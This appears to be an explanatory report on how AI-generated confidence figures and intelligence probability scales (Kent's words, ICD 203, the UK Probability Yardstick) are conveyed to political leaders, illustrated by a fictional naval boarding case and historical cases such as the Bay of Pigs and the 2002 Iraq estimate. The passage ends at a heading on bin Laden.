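# Communicating uncertainty and confidence in AI recommendations to political leaders

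## Probability, confidence and advice: the terms and the people involved

Communicating uncertainty means telling a decision-maker how likely a claim is to be true and how much to trust that estimate. Intelligence analysts and military staffs have done this for political leaders since the mid-twentieth century, and have disagreed about how to do it for just as long. AI systems now produce part of the material these staffs handle, and their output can include a figure for the system's confidence. In this report, the leader is the civilian head of government or minister who decides on the use of force and is not an expert in AI or statistics. The briefer is the official or officer who presents the system's output to the leader and is accountable for it. An AI adviser is an AI system, mostly a language model, whose output recommends a course of action or supports a recommendation.

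### A ship and a percentage

In this fictional case, a navy has shadowed a freighter, the *Orsa*, for two days. A satellite photograph shows workers loading long crates at a port that smugglers of missile parts have used before, and after sailing the crew switched off the ship's tracking transmitter for eleven hours. At ten in the evening the naval staff's planning system, which runs on a language model, produces a page that recommends boarding and ends, "I am 85% confident in this recommendation." The prime minister must decide before about four in the morning, when the *Orsa* will enter the waters of a neutral state, where the navy may not follow. Boarding could kill sailors over a cargo of irrigation pumps, while letting the ship go could allow missiles to reach people who intend to fire them.

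She cannot yet use the sentence, because nobody has told her what the 85% refers to. It might be the chance that missile parts are aboard, that a search party would find them, that the boarding would end without deaths, or that boarding is better than every other option. She could learn little about one of these from a figure for another, and the last cannot even be checked until someone defines "better". She also does not know how the number was produced, or how often earlier recommendations given with 85% confidence proved sound. Even if the 85% were clear and trustworthy, she would still have to make the decision. If it were the chance that parts are aboard, roughly one boarding in seven on such evidence would find nothing, and only she can judge whether that is acceptable.

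### What the words mean

A probability, or likelihood, is a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how likely a stated event or fact is. "A 30% chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow" names an event, a place and a day, so by tomorrow night anyone can check whether it rained. Probabilities also apply to facts that are already settled but unknown. The crates on the *Orsa* either hold missile parts or do not, and a probability describes how strongly the available evidence points one way. Two analysts with different evidence can honestly give different figures.

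Analytic confidence is how well founded such a figure is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times will say the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Someone asked to predict a tennis match between two strangers may also say 50%, but would change that number at once on hearing that one player had won their last five meetings, whereas more tosses would barely change the coin estimate. Intelligence services rate analytic confidence as low, moderate or high, separately from likelihood, which they often express in words that an official scale ties to percentage ranges. Two estimates of 85% for the *Orsa*'s cargo look identical on a slide, but one based on a photograph, a port worker's account and an intercepted call is better founded than one based on a single informant.

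Machine learning researchers make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which no further information can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can shrink (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The difference matters to the prime minister, who may want to wait for a midnight drone flight if it could settle most of the doubt about the crates.

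Stated confidence is the degree of certainty a language model expresses in its text, in words or as a number. Technical papers call it verbalized confidence. A colleague does the same when she says she is 90% sure the shop closes at six. Some people say they are 90% sure of everything, so the number isn't worth much until the listener knows how often the speaker has been right.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gave a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days she gave 80%, and so on. Calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, so finding either missile parts or pumps on the *Orsa* would not prove whether the 85% was right.

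Calibration alone is also of limited use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the figure which answers to believe. Suppose a system printed 70% beside every ship it flagged, and seven in ten of those ships did carry contraband. The figure would not help a leader choose between two of them.

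That system lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to statements that prove true than to those that prove false. A good doctor says "probably pneumonia" more often about patients who have pneumonia than about those who have a cold. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the ranking counts, so a forecaster who inflates every probability can still have a good AUROC.

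The Brier score is sensitive to both qualities. For N predictions, with pᵢ the probability given to prediction i and yᵢ equal to 1 if it proved true and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. Because the gap is squared, a few confident errors can badly worsen a forecaster's average. A forecast of 85% that a ship is carrying parts scores 0.0225 if the parts are there and 0.7225 if the ship is empty.

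A worked example shows how the three measures come apart. Take 100 days, 30 of them wet, and four forecasters.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster says | Calibrated? | AUROC (ties count half) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 30% every day | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Sharp | 90% on 20 days (18 wet), 15% on 80 days (12 wet) | Yes | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Sharp but overstating | 99% and 60% on those same days | No | 0.79 | 0.28 |
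| Shrugging | 50% every day | No | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The overstating forecaster knows as much about the weather as the sharp one, because both sort the days in the same way. But anyone who took the overstated figures at face value would do worse on this score than someone who relied on an uninformative forecast.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and reports it, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 90% to sound decisive, her expected score is a worse 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The rule can only score claims that turn out to be clearly true or false, so it can't score a recommendation such as "board the ship".

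### Why the machine's figure is not a reading

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. Further training makes it answer questions. When an officer types a request, the program computes a probability for each word or fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each computed given the question and the text already written.

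When a language model writes "I am 85% confident in this recommendation," it generates the number the same way it generates the rest of the text. No mechanism ties that figure to the share of similar recommendations that prove sound, whereas a thermometer's reading depends physically on the temperature, and its maker has checked it against known temperatures. The model may write "85%" because advisers in its training text tend to claim about that much confidence.

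The confidence figure a model states still has some value. In a position paper that reviews earlier experiments and reports no new ones, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three signals: the internal probabilities of the text fragments, the confidence the model states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. For models trained to follow instructions, the stated figure is sometimes better calibrated than the internal one. But a model can do well on one signal and badly on another, and the later stages of training tend to damage calibration even as answers improve. The internal probabilities are also less useful to a briefer because they attach to particular wordings. "Missile parts are aboard" and "the ship is carrying missile parts" make the same claim but can receive different values.

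AI developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration figures.

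### From the system to the leader

Several people handle the 85% before the prime minister hears it. An analyst loads the photograph and the tracking data. A planning officer asks the system for options, perhaps more than once, and keeps the answer that reads best. Someone condenses the page into a slide. The briefer, a colonel, presents the slide and says the system is 85% sure. The planning officer may have known that the photograph was four days old and that an earlier attempt had produced 70%. Unless she told the colonel, the prime minister has no way to find out.

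A language model can be used at any stage of this chain, to summarise reports, translate an intercept or draft the slide, so the leader may not know that one was involved. Elected officials already receive such text. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described American defence officials promoting this use. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told the *New York Times* that no state has given AI control over launching nuclear weapons, but that AI systems now shape the information and analysis that a launch decision would rest on (remarks relayed by Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*).

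### What is publicly known in late 2026

Officials have publicly confirmed that American military staff routinely use language models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) counted more than 1.6 million users of the department's in-house platform, GenAI.mil, in its first six months. By September, the department's top AI officer claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Staff can choose between versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents this as a chance to get a second and third opinion, though models trained on much the same text are unlikely to be as independent as three separate people.

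User counts don't show what people ask. MeriTalk's November article *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a more concrete example. In it, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, says an AI agent cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short account of an event on the ground, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The timings are his own, and he gave no figure for errors.

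The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 brought AI closer to decisions on force. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, confirmed that AI tools first screen incoming data before human analysts verify it, but he declined to name the tools (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). His commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans always make the final decision to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). Lieutenant General Michael Conley told lawmakers that AI had helped to lower the classification of secret intelligence so that drone operators could see it sooner (National Herald, *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*). In these accounts, none of the three identified a language model.

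The claims that name a specific model have weaker backing. Unnamed people familiar with the operations told Manson that Anthropic's Claude runs inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting software, and had become central to the campaign. Anthropic declined to comment. A senior Pentagon official said the military had used xAI's Grok in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a Turkish report that presents this as an allegation. Around the time the strikes began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over terms of use and gave contractors six months to stop working with it. A briefer who had tracked how often one model's 85% estimates proved right could lose the use of that record within those six months, because it would not apply to a replacement model.

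Maven's part in the war also shows how a machine can answer a narrower question than the one the leader faces. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, yet nine months later the war had no conclusive end (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that such systems generate targets efficiently but do not address whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders had confused the two.

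The campaign's worst known error was a strike on an elementary school in Minab. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people there, according to TRT World. A preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence. A fence had separated the school from a military base in 2016, but military databases still listed the site as an active target. It was still unclear whether an AI tool was involved, but any system that used those databases could have assigned high confidence to the wrong building.

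Oversight is limited. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). None of these accounts describes a language model giving a head of government a recommendation to use force with a percentage attached, so the *Orsa* case goes a step beyond the public record.

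The public material on China is mostly opinion, and outsiders can learn little from it about which systems the military uses. Al Bayan, summarising the *New York Times*, reports that two Chinese military institutes warned this year that algorithms could amplify false data in a crisis and push commanders into catastrophic decisions. Writing in the armed forces' newspaper, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *辩证看待精确指挥* ("a dialectical view of precise command"), argued that precision in command is only ever relative, that floods of data can create new kinds of fog, and that commanders must practise deciding on incomplete information. In November the same newspaper, PLA Daily, published *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), on uncertainty in AI-assisted command. Its thesis is that the technology has embedded uncertainty in every link of the command chain, where it is better hidden, rather than removing it. The age of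 the photograph behind the prime minister's slide would be an example of this hidden uncertainty.

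## How intelligence services came to fix the meaning of probability words

The briefer who has to explain the 85% works under rules written for human analysts. In the United States the main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns percentage ranges to seven degrees of likelihood. British analysts use a similar table, the Probability Yardstick. Both came after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but American analysts first tried to fix the meaning of probability words half a century earlier, after a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia.

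### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent was a historian who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates and later led it. The Board produced National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies on large questions such as Soviet intentions. Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, written for the CIA's in-house journal, begins with an officer giving a briefing on photographs from a reconnaissance flight.

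The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The camera recorded it, so Kent counted this as close to plain fact. The officer then calls it "almost certainly" a military airfield. Somebody knows whether that is true, but the officer has to infer it from the aircraft on the field and the look of the buildings, and Kent thought such evidence brought the officer about 90% of the way to certainty. Last, the officer says the owners will probably lengthen the runway sooner or later. Perhaps nobody knows that, because the owners may not have decided. The *Orsa* file contains the same three kinds of statement. The crates were photographed, their contents have to be inferred, and perhaps nobody knows what the crew will do when a boarding party appears.

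In March 1951 the Board issued an estimate of the chance that the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. The Board wrote in its key sentence that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had meant. Kent said that his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

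Kent then asked the other members of the Board the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest spread in between. All the members had approved the wording, each supposing that the others agreed, though some thought an attack unlikely and others thought it very probable. This account rests on Kent's recollection of a single estimate, and the members gave their odds only after it had gone out, but researchers have since put his question to much larger groups.

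Kent and a colleague on the Board, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, blamed the careless use of "possible". The word covers everything between the impossible and the certain. In Kent's example of a ten-horse race, any horse can possibly win, even the one with three legs. He and Foster wanted to reserve "possible" for important matters on which the evidence supports no odds at all, and to use it without modifiers. "Serious possibility" broke that rule because "serious" suggests odds without specifying them.

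They then drew up a table, starting from eleven phrases that seemed to convey different degrees of likelihood and attaching a number to each. This implied finer distinctions than their evidence could support, and readers would have missed the differences anyway. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five steps. The last column below shows the range calculated from each "give or take".

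| Kent's expression | Odds | Give or take | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

Kent warned readers that if an estimate called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, its writers still saw about one chance in four that he would. Kent also saw that a correct word can mislead. A 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, but a writer who follows the chart and calls the event "improbable" will sound much more dismissive than the number warrants. Kent advised using a few more words in such cases.

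### Why Kent's chart did not become the rule

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the chart. A retired intelligence officer, Washington Platt, put a version of it in a book, and people in a few estimating offices pasted it on the wall. Some people proposed printing it inside the back cover of every estimate. But several senior people whose work depended on such judgements never looked into it, and others looked at it and laughed. Foster soon left. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and spent the following years trying to convert colleagues one at a time.

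Sherman Kent called his firmest opponents the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". The poets thought that writers on speculative matters could hope to communicate only in a broad sense, and that phrases such as "may well" had a useful flavour. One of them told Kent that his artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent replied that such phrases hinted at odds while their writers avoided stating any.

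The poets' best argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that a reader who takes in only the general drift will miss the writer's precision. Kent agreed and said he deplored it. The objection applies equally to the scales now in use, because a prime minister who has never seen the table will read "very likely" as she always has.

By Kent's own account, the chart would have been impractical even if the "poets" had not opposed it, because writers needed synonyms and the list kept growing. He recalled that General Walter Bedell Smith, then Director of Central Intelligence, introduced "we believe" in a revision he wrote himself, and nobody would tell a director that his wording was not permissible. The added terms also caused problems in combination. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them makes "we believe it likely" mean 56%,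 which almost nobody who writes the phrase intends.

Meanwhile, the people who did like fixed definitions had built systems that contradicted one another. Photo-interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Military attachés graded the content of their reports from 1 to 6 and put "possibly true" in the middle of the scale, where Kent thought "possible" should never be. A reader of these documents had no way to know that the same terms meant different things in each.

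Kent also described pressure to produce figures when no honest figure existed. By convention, his office could not write that something was impossible to estimate. An official who needed the number of Chinese long-range missiles for some future year would say that the data were essential, that nobody expected perfect accuracy, and that he would otherwise have to ask people who knew less. The estimators usually gave in, with heavy reservations. They once had to guess how a country might divide an imagined stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, and they overprinted the tables in red in case someone separated them from the written cautions. In the *Orsa* case, the 85% went from the planning system's page to the colonel's slide with no such marking.

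### Fixed scales after the Iraq war

Two failures revived the idea of a common vocabulary: the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which the next section examines. In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress ordered regular evaluation of finished intelligence, including whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence" in their judgements. The task went to the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. ODNI set the standards in Directive 203 in 2007, and its staff have since evaluated hundreds of finished reports and interviewed senior readers. The version now in force is *Analytic Standards*, which James Clapper signed as director in January 2015.

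In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported on the Iraq intelligence in July 2004. Witnesses told it that some readers of papers from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees intelligence assessments for ministers, saw deliberate gradations in phrases such as "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows". In fact, the drafters had no glossary and were using ordinary English. The government later appointed a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis (now Intelligence Assessment), whose office issues the Probability Yardstick.

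The table shows the two scales side by side. The American directive has two sets of words, and the table lists the first before "or" and the second after it.

| US terms (Directive 203) | US range | UK term (Probability Yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
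| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

American analysts must draw their terms from one of the two sets or, if they mix the sets, add a note that the paired words mean the same thing.

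The scales match fairly well above 55% and differ below it. An American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and a minister might react quite differently to the two. The British phrase also puts an adjective before "possibility", which Kent forbade. Readers with the Yardstick to hand can look up the percentage range, but others have to guess what the phrase means, as the State Department official did in 1951.

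Suppose the planning system's 85% were the chance that missile parts are aboard the *Orsa*. An American analyst would call that "very likely" and a British one "highly likely". On Kent's chart it is only "probable", and Kent listed "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain". A word's meaning therefore depends on the table it comes from, and a briefer who borrows a phrase from an allied service's paper has to check which table its writers used.

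The American bands touch, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have five-point gaps between them, which show that the limits are approximate and save analysts from arguing over whether a judgement belongs at 19% or 21%, a distinction nobody can draw about a foreign government's intentions. An analyst who thinks the chance is around 22% has to decide which neighbouring term fits better. This suits someone who starts from a general impression and looks for a word, but it suits a briefer who starts from a language model's figure less well. No British term covers 52% or 78%, so the briefer has to move such a figure into a band or give the number itself.

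### How confidence became a separate rating

Kent's chart gave the odds but did not separately rate how much evidence supported them. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, the American agencies' own college, traced how that second rating developed. Their paper, which ODNI released in 2024, uses information up to April 2019.

In the 1950s "confidence" had a mostly statistical meaning. A 1953 paper on Soviet production figures, for example, proposed restating each estimate to show how much confidence it deserved, much as a pollster gives a margin of error. Platt, the officer who had reprinted Kent's chart, argued in 1957 that analysts should make clear to readers how reliable their facts were, how precise their quantities were and how probable their conclusions were.

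In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, ran the first experiment with two parallel scales. Its analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgement was right and a letter for their confidence in the sources, but the agency dropped the scheme. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, an interagency committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood words to percentages, so even the specialists were using "confidence" to mean likelihood as well. By 2000 the most important estimates stated confidence levels explicitly, but nobody had defined them. The 2002 estimate on Iraq also used undefined levels.

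The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but again gave no definition. According to the National Intelligence University researchers, most agencies agreed on the labels low, moderate and high but disagreed about the criteria for assigning them. All the agencies put the quality of the sources first. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was planting false information. The National Intelligence Council, which by then wrote the national estimates, included a box headed "What We Mean When We Say" in its papers.

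Senior officials who read the reports complained, especially about sentences that contained both ratings. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may attach "high" to the attack. In guidance issued in 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, defined confidence as mainly reflecting the analyst's trust in the sources. He told the staff of the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief, the classified morning summary for the president, to put the two ratings in separate statements.

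The 2015 directive extended that rule to every agency. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI lets analysts base the confidence level on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their own understanding of the subject. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and where appropriate name the developments that would change their view. British assessments likewise rate analytical confidence as low, moderate or high, separately from the Yardstick term.

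The planning system's sentence "I am 85% confident in this recommendation" does not fit these rules. It attaches a number from the likelihood scale to the word for the soundness of the evidence. It also applies that number to a recommendation, whereas likelihood under the directive refers to an event or development, and American intelligence agencies do not make policy recommendations, as ODNI states in its account of the standards. If the colonel found that the 85% referred to the cargo and was credible, he could write, "It is very likely that the *Orsa* is carrying missile parts. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the photograph shows crates but not their contents and is four days old."

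Probability and confidence remain connected even when they are stated in separate sentences. The university's researchers called the two judgements "separate but not separable" and illustrated this with an invented invasion. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and, in the next sentence, that confidence in this is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because evidence too weak to inspire confidence cannot support near-certainty. That version still satisfies the directive because it uses two sentences, so a briefer who checks only the grammar would miss the contradiction.

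The researchers judged that confidence levels had largely failed to serve their purpose. The same things raise or lower both a probability and confidence in it, so neither analysts nor readers were sure what the confidence rating added. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Agencies were still issuing new explanatory notes in December 2018. The paper set out four options: keep the levels with better guidance, rebuild them on a sounder theory, replace them, or do nothing. The researchers invited readers to choose among these in a survey and planned a second paper on the results.

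### Whether Directive 203 has changed since 2015

The directive's seven bands, two sets of words and rule that likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences have not changed since January 2015. ODNI has made two amendments, which it calls technical. The first redefined the role of the official to whom analysts can complain about bias or political pressure. The copy on ODNI's website is dated 21 January 2022, which must be wrong, because the amendment cites a memorandum from August of that year. The second requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. It is undated but probably followed the December 2025 defence act, which has a section on annual training (U.S. Congress, 2025).

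The directive still appears in a July 2026 copy of the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*. This alone is weak evidence that it remains in force, because ODNI no longer updates the page and, according to a notice there, officials are reviewing all such policies for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent list, showed no successor that month. In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) treated the directive as current.

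That bill, which reached the U.S. Congress in May 2026, would turn most of the directive into law. Analysts would have to explain both likelihood and confidence and to use one of the directive's sets of probability words. The bill omits the rule against combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence. Reports would also need a section on how the analysts had handled sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives, but the bill exempts anything under 300 words and anything for the President's Daily Brief. The standards would still apply to the Brief, but it would not have to explain to the president, who decides on the use of force, how the analysts had met them.

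It is unclear whether the bill will pass. Congress passed the previous year's intelligence act as part of the annual defence act, and it could do the same with the new bill. As of mid-November 2026, however, Congress had not passed the new defence act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that act's future as uncertain after elections that will change control of both chambers.

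### Proposals to change the scale, and the arrival of AI

Some critics want fewer bands, and The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, by a former analyst, proposed four in place of seven. The former analyst had written or edited thousands of assessments and recalled that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, because analysts found it cumbersome and preferred a plain "likely" or "unlikely". This is one person's impression, though a well-placed one. The complaint that the scale demands accuracy to within five points is overstated, since the "likely" and "unlikely" bands each span 25 points. The article also unintentionally supports fixed definitions, because the former analyst wanted customers to know that an event was "likely, and more than probable", although the directive treats those two words as equivalent.

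The same writer suggested asking a language model for the odds and comparing them with the analysts' own. In a trial using the proposed scale, ChatGPT rated a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine "Possible (30–50%)". If the two estimates differ, that might start a useful discussion in the office, but without a record of the model's earlier answers, the analysts can't tell which estimate is nearer the truth.

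Other proposals start from the fact that Directive 203 doesn't mention AI. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the intelligence agencies' AI directive of January 2025, doesn't fill the gap on analytic bias, since it refers readers back to Directive 203. Parts of Directive 203 could still apply to AI, because analysts must already describe the quality and credibility of their "sources, data, and methodologies", and a language model could reasonably count as a methodology. But the confidence rating presupposes an analyst who understands the subject and has weighed the evidence, and Directive 203 gives no guidance on how to rate a judgement that a model drafted and a person approved.

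The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, called for an update to make clear who owns the analysis. In May 2026, The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* called for standards covering the data fed to an AI system, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. It also called for dashboards and graphics to show uncertainty as written reports do, because very good visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. The Senate bill takes up a small part of these proposals with a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or altered.

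*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA journal that published Kent, warns that writing with AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, even though their standards value dissent. If that happened, several analysts who consulted the same model could all arrive at "very likely", and a leader would mistake their agreement for independent support. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask the more basic question of how anyone could verify that a language model's output meets Directive 203.

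## How leaders have misread probability and confidence

A State Department official discovered in 1951 that he had misread "a serious possibility" by asking Sherman Kent what odds the Board had meant. Leaders' misreadings are rarely so well documented. To show that a leader misread an estimate, a historian has to know what the advisers meant, what they wrote or said, and what the leader understood, ideally from notes made at the time. The famous cases usually lack evidence of at least one of these. The leader may also have understood the estimate and either exploited its vagueness or overrode it. A briefer can correct a misreading with better wording, but this does much less for a leader who has already decided.

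### The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" in 1961

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA was preparing to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. On 3 February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the defense secretary their assessment of the plan's military side (*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, in Foreign Relations of the United States). After sixteen findings, several of them critical, the Chiefs wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

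In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the CIA's plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, but they attached no percentage to the phrase. Histories usually report that General David Gray, who led the evaluation, meant about three in ten. That figure rests on his recollection long after the defeat, when a low number would have looked wiser than a high one. If it is right, a US intelligence analyst today would have to call the same chance "unlikely".

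It was also unclear what the chance applied to. The evaluators had split the exiles' mission into three parts: getting ashore, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings, and joining the guerrillas if Castro's army drove them out. They thought the force should be able to manage the landing and the retreat. In their detailed discussion they gave a "fair chance" only to the beachhead, because it depended on popular support, but in the summary they used the same words for the "ultimate success" of the whole plan.

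The Chiefs wrote that this success would need a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces. But according to the teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, Richard Bissell, who ran the project at the CIA, had decided the previous November to rely mainly on the landing force and very little on resistance inside Cuba. Kennedy's military and intelligence advisers therefore disagreed about what would make the plan work.

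The Chiefs also admitted they knew little about the troops. They based their view of the exiles' fighting quality on "second and third hand reports". The rifle companies had done no landing exercises, and only 18 of the 826 men in the brigade had logistic duties. The Chiefs asked for a team of officers to go and assess the troops. A modern analyst would describe this as low confidence. A busy reader could easily remember the last phrase and forget the rest.

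No known note from the time records what Kennedy took the Joint Chiefs' phrase "fair chance" to mean, so it is uncertain whether he misread it. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, later insisted that he had promised the president only a good fighting chance, which is not much clearer. The Chiefs were also judging a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to hills where the exiles could retreat. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous, so the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, where that retreat was no longer practical. Castro's forces defeated the exiles there within three days in April 1961. The Chiefs' wording was bad, but it described a different plan from the one that failed. Its vagueness may also have suited both Kennedy, who wanted Castro gone, and officers who did not want to veto the CIA.

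### "High confidence" on Iraq in 2002

In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, American analysts stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its missile, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and expanding some of them. After the United States invaded in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

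*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) proposes two possible readings of the analysts' "high confidence". They may have thought the judgement about 90% likely to be true, which is how the public debate treated it. Or they may have thought it only about 60% likely, and used "high confidence" to convey that most analysts agreed it was probably correct. A leader weighing an invasion might act very differently on 60% than on 90%, but officials and commentators hardly discussed the difference at the time.

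The evidence was circumstantial, and analysts interpreted it in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. This is legitimate if readers know how much of the conclusion rests on the past and how much on new reporting, but the published versions did not make this clear. The estimate included a dissent from the State Department, whose analysts disputed that the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for building uranium centrifuges. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought the analysts' biggest mistake, worse than reaching the wrong conclusion, was never rigorously asking themselves how confident they were.

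That makes it hard to accuse the leader of misreading them, because they had no agreed meaning. The order of events also makes a simple misreading less likely. Vice President Dick Cheney had declared in August 2002, more than a month before the estimate, that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so the administration's public certainty did not come from the document. Members of Congress, who voted on the war that October, are more likely to have misread the estimate, but there is no good measure of what they took "high confidence" to mean.

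### Bin Laden and the coin flip

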